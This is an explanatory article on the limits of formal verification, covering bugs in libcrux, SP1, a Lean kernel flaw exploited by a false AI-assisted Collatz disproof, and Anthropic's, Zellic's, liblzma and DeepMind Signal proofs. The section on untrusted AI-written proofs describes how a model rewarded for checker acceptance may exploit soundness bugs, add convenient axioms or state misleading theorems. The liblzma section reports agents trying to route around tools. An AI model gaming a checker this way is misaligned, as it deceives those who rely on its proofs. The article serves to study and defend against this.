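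In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different ML-DSA keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The fault was in an unproved substitute for an instruction that some Arm processors lack. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, then looked for more faults. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), its paper, describes five more in libcrux and related packages, all in unproved code. One let a message counter return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which repeats a value that must never repeat and can expose the messages' contents. Another was a missing check that the relevant standard explicitly requires. The firm objected most to the marketing. Cryspen, libcrux's developer, had promised "the highest level of assurance", and customers could easily take that to cover the whole library.

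Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), agreeing that verified libraries have bugs and that the documentation should be more precise. Only some of libcrux's modules have proofs, the library is a pre-release, and its users also have to trust the Rust compiler and the verification tools. Bhargavan cited the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use, which has 135,000 lines of generated code and about 1,800 lines of unproved C around it. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unproved C. Bhargavan wrote that in libcrux "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

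Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) was published the same day in response and reports three errors in specifications and proofs. The clearest concerns rounding in ML-KEM, which shrinks numbers to *d* bits to save space and later expands them. To expand *x*, it computes 3329 × *x* ÷ 2*ᵈ* and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the fraction, so the amount to add here is half of 2*ᵈ*. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the shrinking step, where the divisor is 3,329. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gives 832 when the answer should be 0. For *d* = 11, the formula still gives the right answer for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, so Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly in writing that it is wrong on every input at every size ML-KEM uses.

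The specification of encryption also left out a conversion step, and a lemma (a small theorem used in proving a larger one) stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. In both specification errors the running code was correct, so any attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs by default without checking them, while a status page listed the modules as fully verified. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change to the library requires all the code to be verified again.

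Later in February, Symbolic Software (2026) reported two faults in the running ML-DSA code and a false assumption that undermined some of the ML-DSA proofs. Cryspen fixed the two code faults in early March. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

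The companies also quarrelled over conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient while Cryspen investigates. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Symbolic Software's side, reports that Bhargavan told The Register "we did not do great with these advisories". It also reports that Cryspen later filed its own advisories with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

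The two sides disagree less about the technical facts than their tone suggests. Bhargavan's claim may well be true of code with a finished proof, but Symbolic Software showed that some code listed as verified had no finished proof. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. By Kobeissi's account, the two projects differ in how clearly they document what the proofs cover and in whether they run the proofs automatically.

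Even a finished proof can miss a bug if its precondition is too narrow. SP1 Hypercube lets one computer check that another ran a program correctly. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, announced formal proofs covering 62 processor instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a mistake in how SP1 implemented one of these instructions, a jump to a computed address. The official definition requires the processor to clear the last bit of the address before jumping, and SP1 left this out. The theorem assumed that the address was already a multiple of four, so it did not apply to any address where SP1 went wrong. A standard test suite caught the mistake. Compilers almost never produce jumps that need this step, so the practical harm was probably small.

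### A flaw in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's core and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted it.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and, from that, any false statement. Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to this flaw and reported it on 28 July, and the Lean team had a fix an hour later. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) brought the flaw to a wider security audience on 2 August and advised organisations that use Lean for critical work to recheck their proofs.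 Brossard wrote that no stable release contained the fix, but *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) gives 28 July as the date of a stable release that did.

The flaw posed little risk to honest authors, because Lean's normal interface would have rejected the faulty definition. Exploiting the flaw required a program that bypassed the interface.

nanoda did not share the core's bug. It had an unrelated one, which its maintainers had fixed about a week before the report, and Kumar had used the older version. The false proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

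Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt independent checkers altogether, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main checker had missed. Contrary evidence came within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the core with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every further mistake they found. The team was deliberately looking for flaws, so Paulson may still be right that independent checkers have rarely stopped a false theorem in practice, but until recently hardly anyone was trying to get one past a checker.

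The Collatz flaw was one of several. A week earlier, the Lean team had repaired another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the core. Some repaired flaws that could have let a false proof through, and others were precautions.

De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October Lean came with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory contains none. Lean's original core checked that proof, so a bug in the core could in principle have let through a false proof about con-leche. De Moura is more concerned about Lean's compiler and its runtime, where fuzzing had found lean-zip's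 overflow. The team therefore also translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to share a bug with Lean's, so running both versions gives good protection against bugs in either.

### Code that changes after the proof

Starknet is a blockchain that held about $400 million of its users' assets in July 2026. It relies on stwo, software that produces a short cryptographic certificate showing that a batch of transactions followed the rules. StarkWare, which develops stwo, had verified some of its components in Lean and paid for an outside audit in July 2025.

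In June 2026 StarkWare's programmers reorganised the code that checks certificates and dropped a safeguard that the audit had relied on. An AI auditor built by Axiom, a company with its own competing system, found the gap within days. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that the AI auditor forged a certificate for a false calculation and that the checking software accepted it. Only an authorised operator can submit certificates to Starknet, so no assets were at risk, and StarkWare soon fixed the flaw. Axiom at first wrote that the audit had missed the flaw, but corrected this in August after the auditing firm objected.

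This case shows how quickly assurance goes out of date. A later version of a program has the same guarantee only if somebody runs the proof again, as the seL4 team does. Sun's account doesn't show that the changed code had ever been proved, however, so the edit may not have invalidated a proof.

### Whether the bugs discredit verification

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program wrongly. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source compilers. They also tested CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct in Rocq, and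 found bugs in the unproved parts. After the developers fixed these, CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith found no wrong translations, despite about six years of processor time spent testing it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by manual code review and testing of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven of the 16 were in the thin layer of unproved code between the verified part and the network, disk or operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

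| Where the bugs were | lean-zip | libcrux and related code | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved or trusted code | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Specifications and proofs | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Proved code that broke its specification | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these bugs violated a sound theorem, as the last row shows. Defenders of verification cite this, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a sound theorem cannot fail while its assumptions hold. The same would be true of a library with one proved line and 100,000 unproved ones. A better test is whether proved code has fewer bugs than similar unproved code when someone searches both equally hard. The Csmith study comes closest to this test, and its results strongly favour proof, even allowing for CompCert being smaller than GCC and optimising less.

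This defence does not answer Symbolic Software's complaint, which is about what buyers understand by "formally verified". People who chose libcrux for its proofs still got the wrong keys on some machines. Attackers can also take advantage of this partial coverage by searching only the code without proofs, which makes up about 1 per cent of HACL*.

### When an untrusted AI writes the proof

Until recently, the people who wrote proofs in Lean wanted them to be right, so a flaw in its core proof checker did little harm. They were unlikely to write the peculiar definition behind the Collatz proof by accident. An AI model may learn to exploit such flaws if its training rewards it whenever the checker accepts a proof, because that reinforces any method that works. A machine-written proof therefore deserves the same trust as a person's only if the checker can withstand deliberate attack.

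The essay *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* describes how an AI can get a worthless proof accepted by adding a convenient assumption, proving a subtly different statement, or exploiting the checker. When the essay appeared, users of Agda, another proof assistant, had filed 83 reports of ways to prove a contradiction, and nine were still open. Brossard quotes de Moura as expecting more such attacks on Lean: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

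Added assumptions are the easiest to catch. Lean calls a statement that it accepts without proof an axiom, and one command lists every axiom behind a theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) runs this command on a very short false proof of that theorem. The proof relies on a bug that the security firm found while using GPT-5.6, in which one of Lean's text-handling functions gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition did. Lean lets a proof use the results of compiled code but records this as an additional axiom, which appeared in the command's list. The command did not help with the Collatz proof, for which it listed no axioms.

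A tool called comparator also guards against a changed statement. The user writes the theorem in one file and the AI supplies its proof in another. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator confirms that both files state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's core accepts it. It handles the untrusted file inside a sandbox, so the guarantee also depends on that sandbox. Comparator alone could accept a false proof that exploited the Collatz flaw. If the user also switches on nanoda, a false proof has to get past both Lean's core and nanoda, which is why Lean's developers urged users to install the latest version of nanoda.

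*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that determined deception will still succeed, and offers a bet that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and takes experienced users at least 48 hours to see through. Many proofs have not even been put through the available checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that nobody has yet tested that code systematically.

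No proof checker can verify that a theorem means what its reader thinks it means. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms or rechecking the proof exposed some of the tricks. Three files passed every automatic check, including nanoda, because they used misleading definitions that a person would notice only by reading them.

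AI models also make this kind of mistake without any apparent intent to deceive. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that was asked to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5. Because the premise can never be true, Lean will accept a proof of the false statement. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they draw on academic studies. In one, an AI agent got 89.5 per cent of its graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the originals. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications, so a second model cannot yet replace a person who knows what the program is supposed to do.

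## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

Some specifications can be written with little knowledge of what a program is for. For example, a library that reads images and one that unpacks archives should both never crash or write outside their own memory, whatever file they receive. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used this requirement to verify existing software in bulk. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

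The seL4 team kept its kernel small so that a proof would be feasible, and the agents that wrote lean-zip used a language built for proofs. Most software in use was written without proofs in mind. If AI can prove properties of that code as it stands, developers don't have to rewrite it first.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

All 123 libraries are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Before the service can fuzz a library, somebody has to write a small test program that takes a block of bytes from the fuzzer, passes it to one of the library's functions and discards the result. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the test might try to read the bytes as JSON and then release the memory it used.

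Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. If *P* is the compiled test program, the theorem is roughly this:

For every input *d* shorter than 64 megabytes, *P* run on *d* exits normally.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition its author expected always to hold is false). Ruling out crashes alone would not be enough, because a write to the wrong address often lands in memory the program is not using at that moment, and the program keeps running.

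The project proved theorems for 239 test programs in total, because some libraries have several. The tests already existed, so nobody could design them to make the proofs easy. This reduces the risk that an AI will choose a convenient specification for its own code. However, the theorems cover only what the tests cover, so they do not apply to a function that no test calls.

### Modelling the machine and covering every input

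The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. Rocq has no built-in model of a processor, so the project needed a mathematical one. The machine's state in such a model is the contents of its memory and registers (the processor's small set of working slots) and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction is a rule that turns one state into the next. A program also relies on the operating system to get memory, read input and report that it has finished, so the model includes how Linux responds to a running program. According to EconoTimes, each program in the model has a single thread (one sequence of instructions running at a time), a fixed amount of memory, and all the library code it needs copied into one file.

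A small loop shows how one proof can cover inputs of every length. Suppose an input of *n* bytes is stored from address *b* onwards, and a program reads it one byte at a time. A counter *i* starts at 0. On each pass the program stops if *i* = *n*, and otherwise reads the byte at *b* + *i* and adds 1 to *i*. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*.

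1. On the first pass *i* = 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the program does not stop, then *i* is not *n*, and the invariant gives *i* < *n*. The address *b* + *i* therefore lies between *b* and *b* + *n* − 1, inside the input.
3. After the program adds 1, *i* is still at most *n*, so the invariant holds on the next pass.

Every read is therefore safe, whatever the values of *n* and the bytes. The loop also ends, because *n* − *i* shrinks by one on each pass. Invariants for real programs are much harder to find. A program that unpacks a compressed file may run out of input in the middle of a block and resume later, so its invariant has to describe every half-finished state it could be in.

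Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq checked them. A stuck proof attempt can mean either that Claude has not found the right argument or that the program can fail. When there was a real bug, Claude also wrote a patch, and the corrected program could then be proved not to crash.

Proving properties of compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, which is a considerable gain given that Csmith found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM. The proof also covers the supporting code copied into the program. lean-zip's memory flaw was in the runtime, which its theorems did not cover, but a theorem about the whole compiled program would have had to account for that code. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) adds that one model of a processor works for programs written in many languages, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model of each language.

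### What the proofs found

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, as Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Keles says the same project produced a billion lines but doesn't explain what that includes. Anthropic says the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and a buffer overflow, now listed in the public catalogue of flaws, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. That is a high number for libraries that had been through years of automatic testing, but the accounts do not break the bugs down by severity, and many may be minor.

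A comparison on seven planted bugs supports the same conclusion. Random testing (fuzzing) missed five of them and the proof missed none. The proof's result was almost guaranteed, because if a planted bug can make the program fail under the model, the theorem is false and a sound checker cannot accept a proof of it. Fuzzing's poor result is more informative, though seven bugs are too few to give a reliable miss rate.

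Attempting a proof is useful for finding bugs even if the proof is never finished. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to express another Anthropic product in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes, some for race conditions, errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks run. Tolmach and Klaus note that this approach finds bugs effectively but does not prove the remaining code correct.

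According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, and the parts of the model that users have to trust. Holding back the proofs about patched programs is sensible if some of the patches have not yet reached users, but outsiders cannot recheck those proofs in the meantime. Since Claude failed on some programs, the 239 are its successes and not a random sample of what it tried.

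For patched programs, the theorem is about the version with Claude's corrections, so users benefit only once they have installed it.

### Why the proofs are so long

cJSON, a small library for reading and writing JSON, gives an idea of the proportions. The proof deals with 391 lines of C and is about 630,000 lines long, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C.

Much of that is due to working on compiled code. OpenNET puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, the cJSON proof would correspond to a program of about 19,000 instructions. A line of C usually compiles to only a few instructions, so 391 lines cannot account for nearly that many. The rest probably come from supporting code copied into the program, such as routines that allocate memory and convert text to numbers.

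A mathematician who notices that 50 cases are alike will prove one general lemma and apply it 50 times, because a person has to write and maintain the proof. An AI model can instead prove each case separately, since nobody has to read the result.

| Code | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| Main decoding function of liblzma | 338 lines of C | 183,268 | 542 per line |
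| cJSON | 391 lines of C | about 630,000 | about 1,600 per line |
| Typical program in the Anthropic project | 18,000 instructions | about 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

The ratios do not measure how much each proof achieves. The seL4 proof is the strongest, although it is the shortest relative to its code. It shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while the cJSON proof shows only that the program does not fail.

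### What the theorems leave out

EconoTimes notes that the theorems do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs. The theorems apply only to what the 239 test programs do with inputs under 64 megabytes, so they do not cover an application that calls the same library in a different order, with different settings or with a larger file.

The programs in the model also differ from the ones people use. Anthropic acknowledges, in a description Leip quotes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), that most people run these libraries on Arm processors or on x86, the design used in most PCs and servers. They also usually rely on dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries from separate files when it starts, and on glibc, the standard C library of most Linux systems. The verified programs contain musl, a smaller alternative. OpenNET adds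 that the proofs do not cover programs that run several threads at once, or hardware that malfunctions.

The proofs are still useful to someone with an ordinary laptop. Most memory flaws come from mistakes in the C code, and these tend to be present on every processor. If Claude repaired such a mistake to complete a RISC-V proof, the repair helps everyone who compiles the corrected source. But for x86, the proof is only strong evidence that the library does not crash, because a different compiler can translate the same C differently, and glibc has its own code for tasks such as reserving memory.

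These theorems also do not show that a library's output is correct. A library that returned nonsense for every file without ever failing would satisfy all of them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. For the same reason, a no-crash theorem does not rule out logic bugs, except those that trip an assertion.

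The same project also proved some stronger theorems. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for that compression format, and a verified interpreter for part of the Python language. Both required a specification of correct behaviour, which could not be done just by reusing a fuzz test.

Keles objects that the trusted computing base is still huge. It no longer includes the compiler, but it does include the models of the processor and of Linux, and a mistake in either could undermine a theorem about every possible input. A failed test, by contrast, leaves a bug report that a person can read and reproduce. Leip accepts that people have to check the models but considers this a one-time task, since every later proof uses the same models. Both points are correct, but sharing the models also means that an error in the RISC-V model could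 affect all 239 theorems at once. On the other hand, researchers can test a model by running the same instructions on a real chip and comparing the results, and they have far more reason to do this carefully when the model supports hundreds of proofs.

### An x86 program with the usual C library

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about x86 machine code, the kind that most servers run. They had started work on it in mid-September. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to follow a Linux program containing x86 code and glibc from launch to exit.

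Most of the extra difficulty comes from glibc. Before a C program's own code runs, the C library has to prepare memory and choose between versions of its routines. Leip estimates that glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions in this phase as musl does on RISC-V. For example, the musl routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four branches when compiled for RISC-V. The version that glibc picked on Zellic's computer has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it is hand-optimised to compare many characters at once.

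Zellic and V12 built their model in Lean. Their theorem covers every run, including start-up, reserving memory, reading input and writing output. Every run that reaches the program's own code must end in a specified way. The theorem allows a run to crash during start-up, but still restricts what the program can do before the crash, such as what it can print.

The result assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Like Anthropic's model, this one allows only one thread and does not support dynamic linking. The result removes two of the gaps, the processor and the C library, but only for a small number of demonstration programs. Nobody has yet shown that it scales to 123 libraries, although Leip describes the aim as a reusable framework. Proofs are also feasible for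 Arm processors, since *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved properties of Arm machine code in November.

### The decoder in liblzma

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, August 2026) instead proves theorems about C source code from liblzma, a compression library that many Linux systems include. In 2024, someone hid a backdoor in liblzma by tampering with how it was packaged and built. The attack did not use a memory flaw, so a proof of memory safety would not have stopped it. Shlyakhtun and colleagues chose memory safety because memory flaws account for about 70 per cent of serious security problems at companies such as Microsoft.

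Their AI agents completed proofs of 27 functions. The largest, which does the main decoding, has 338 lines of C, or 1,934 once the compiler expands the abbreviations. Most of the effort went into its proof. The whole project took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days, on a machine with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory.

The whole proof was too long for a single session. An agent typically added a few hundred steps before it ran out of working memory, then left notes for the next agent. A tool split large proofs into separate pieces so that several agents could work at once. Agents could not change a specification. If an agent concluded that a statement was impossible to prove, it had to explain why and propose an exact correction, which a person then approved or rejected. The team also had to block some unproductive behaviours automatically. For example, when Rocq took too long over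 a step because the proof was badly written, agents tended to attribute the delay to the tools and look for a way around them.

These theorems establish more about results than the no-crash theorems do. Each one shows that if the function finishes, its answer matches a mathematical description of what it should compute, but not that the function finishes. A malicious file could make the decoder run forever without contradicting them, whereas EconoTimes' wording of the Anthropic property, that programs "would exit normally", suggests that it excludes endless loops. The liblzma proofs also do not cover the code that reads the outer layer of an .xz file, and each one assumes that the rest of the program uses the function correctly. The theorem about the main decoding function applies to a close variant of the code that people run, because the team had to rewrite the function's control flow,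 whose unusual style the verification tool does not support.

The work exposed a fault that a proof about machine code could easily miss. Given an empty input, the decoder adds zero to a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. In a compiled program this usually just adds zero to zero, which is harmless. But the C standard leaves the result undefined, so a compiler may assume that the addition never happens and optimise the code in ways that do cause harm. A proof about the source code covers whatever any correct compiler might produce. A proof about machine code covers only one compiled program, but it does not depend on the compiler being correct, so neither kind of proof makes the other redundant.

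### What bulk verification would cost

The proof of seL4 in 2009 took 11 person-years, not counting tools and libraries. Proving 239 theorems in a few weeks is a big change, even though each one establishes much less. Some of the saving should grow with scale, because every program that contains musl has the same start-up code and memory allocation routines, and a proof about those routines can be reused for all of them.

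Theorem estimates that covering 95 per cent of the machine code in Nix, a very large collection of free software packages, would cost about $134 million. That is a small sum for protection against a class of attacks on software that much of the world uses. However, Theorem is a verification company, and its estimate relies on several assumptions to extrapolate from a few hundred programs to the whole collection.

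One assumption is that the cost per instruction stays about the same as programs get larger. In Heiser's experience with seL4, effort grew with the square of the specification's size. A no-crash specification stays short however large the program is, which helps, but the invariants needed for the proof grow. Browsers and databases also use many threads, and the present model does not include threads. The liblzma team considered SQLite, a widely used database, but rejected it because of its size or its reliance on features their tool could not handle.

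Another assumption is that every package has a statement to prove. The libraries in OSS-Fuzz come with test programs, and years of fuzzing have already removed their easiest bugs. Much other software has no fuzz tests. A person or an AI model would have to write the missing tests, which again raises the problem of judging whether a specification describes the right behaviour. Tolmach and Klaus argue that specification and modelling have already replaced proof-writing as the bottleneck.

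The figure also covers only one pass through the libraries. A theorem about machine code applies to one exact file, and a new version of the library or a newer compiler produces a different file. Much of the old proof may carry over, and a model that can write 600,000 lines of proof can presumably repair the rest, but the new proof still has to be checked. Some of the liblzma files took hours and up to 20 gigabytes of memory to check. Nix packages change constantly, so the annual cost of keeping the proofs up to date may matter more than the cost of writing them.

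## Proofs about Signal's encryption code

A program that never crashes can still send a message unencrypted or accept an impostor's key. On 10 November 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced its no-crash proofs of compiled code, Google DeepMind published more ambitious proofs. Its AI system, AlphaProof Code, proved that part of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal keeps messages secret and shows who sent them, provided certain mathematical problems are hard. Less than a month later, two AI companies disclosed that some of the mathematics protecting the internet is weaker than cryptographers had believed.

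### How two phones agree on a key

Alice wants to write to Bob, whose phone is switched off, through servers that neither of them trusts. They need a shared key that nobody else can work out, even by reading everything they send. The classic solution is a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even with tiny numbers. Alice and Bob both start from the public number 5, and after every calculation they keep only the remainder on division by 23. Alice picks the secret 7 and sends 5⁷, which leaves 17. Bob picks the secret 3 and sends 5³, which leaves 10. Alice then computes 10⁷, Bob computes 17³, and both get the same key, 14.

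An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but needs one of the secret powers to get 14. With numbers this small, anyone can try every power. At the sizes that real systems use, nobody has published a method fast enough for an ordinary computer. Signal uses points on an elliptic curve in place of remainders, but the principle is the same. A large enough quantum computer could recover the secrets, so Signal changed its handshake in 2023 to add a second kind of secret. The new handshake, PQXDH, goes roughly like this:

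1. Bob publishes several public keys in advance. He signs some of them with his long-term identity key.
2. Alice fetches the keys, checks the signatures and generates a fresh key of her own.
3. She combines her keys with Bob's in four Diffie-Hellman calculations, or three if Bob has run out of single-use keys.
4. She uses another of Bob's keys to create an extra secret, *SS*, and a locked copy of it that only Bob can open. This step uses ML-KEM, the American standard designed to withstand quantum computers.
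5. She computes the session key, *SK*, from all of these values.

Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, writes the last step as

*SK* = KDF(*DH*₁ ‖ *DH*₂ ‖ *DH*₃ ‖ *DH*₄ ‖ *SS*)

where ‖ means "followed by". KDF is a key derivation function, which scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that someone missing any one of them should learn nothing about the result. When Bob's phone comes back on, it computes the same key.

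The signature check in step 2 is easy to get wrong in code. Symbolic Software (2026) illustrates this with Verifpal, its tool for modelling protocols. In a Verifpal model, a single question mark determines whether Alice abandons the session when a signature is bad. Without it, she continues, and a dishonest server can give her its own key instead of Bob's.

After the handshake, the keys keep changing. Each phone holds a chain key *c* and, for every message, computes

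KDF(*c*ₖ) = (*c*ₖ₊₁, *m*ₖ)

The phone encrypts one message with *m*ₖ, keeps *c*ₖ₊₁ for the next, and deletes the old values. This is called a ratchet because the chain is easy to move forwards, but nobody can run the KDF backwards. As the two people exchange messages, their phones also perform new Diffie-Hellman exchanges and mix the results into the chain. In October 2025 Signal announced a further ratchet that mixes in fresh post-quantum secrets, and the whole mechanism is now called the Triple Ratchet. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen helped analyse the new ratchet from the start of its design.

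### The four properties

Suppose a thief copies every key on Bob's phone on Wednesday. The easiest way to understand the properties DeepMind proved is to ask what the thief, or someone watching the network, can do afterwards.

- **Handshake secrecy:** nobody except Alice and Bob can work out the session key that the handshake produces.
- **Authentication:** if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, Alice's phone really sent it.
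- **Forward secrecy:** the stolen keys do not decrypt messages that the thief recorded on Tuesday, because the phone has already deleted the keys to those.
- **Post-compromise security:** once the phones have exchanged fresh secrets without the thief interfering, the thief cannot decrypt Friday's messages either.

These four properties apply to encrypted traffic. A thief holding Bob's phone can read Tuesday's conversation if the phone still displays it. Bhargavan's list of Signal's guarantees also includes deniability, which is not among the four properties. Deniability means that Bob cannot prove to a third party that Alice wrote something.

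### Symbolic and computational proofs

To prove that a message stays secret, cryptographers must first define what an attacker can do. They have two ways of doing this, and DeepMind used both.

A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect. A message *m* encrypted with key *k* is written enc(*m*, *k*), and the only way to recover *m* from it is to have *k*. The attacker controls the network and can intercept, replay, recombine and forge messages in any order, but cannot guess a key or exploit a pattern in the encrypted text. The proof shows that no sequence of permitted actions gives the attacker *m*. This catches mistakes in logic, such as a missing signature check, but it cannot detect weaknesses in the mathematics of the encryption, which the model leaves out.

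A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program that finishes in a reasonable time. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Security properties*, part of a separate effort to describe Signal's handshake in Lean, defines secrecy this way, as a game. The attacker controls the network and may steal long-term keys and the keys of other sessions. The attacker then receives either the real session key or a random string of the same length, depending on a coin toss, and has to say which. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance from one half:

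Adv = | Pr[correct guess] − ½ |

The theorem limits this advantage by showing that any program good at the game could be turned into a program that solves a problem everyone believes to be hard. In a simplified case, the limit might be

Adv ≤ *n* × *ε*

where *n* is the number of sessions and *ε* is the best chance of solving the hard problem with similar computing power. If *ε* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and there are 2⁴⁰ sessions, about a trillion, the advantage is at most 2⁻⁶⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion. The proof establishes the inequality. It does not establish that *ε* is small.

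The rules of the game must also be chosen carefully. An attacker who steals the key of the session under attack wins automatically, so the definition has to exclude this case. If it excludes too many other cases, the theorem may be true but will be useless.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) sets out which of DeepMind's results are of which kind.

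| Result | Kind of proof | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Messages stay confidential and authentic, with forward secrecy and post-compromise security | computational | has ordinary computers |
| The handshake key stays secret | symbolic | records traffic now, gets a quantum computer later |

So the proof of the claim about quantum computers is of the weaker kind, and it covers only the secrecy of the handshake. A Russian news report, *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026), also notes that the work is not a full proof of post-quantum security.

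### From a security goal to an accepted proof

Researchers had already analysed Signal's design. Symbolic Software (2026) mentions a symbolic analysis from 2016, and Cryspen's work on PQXDH in 2023 led to improvements in the handshake. But a correct design does not help if a programmer implements it wrongly. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their theorems as the first to connect protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

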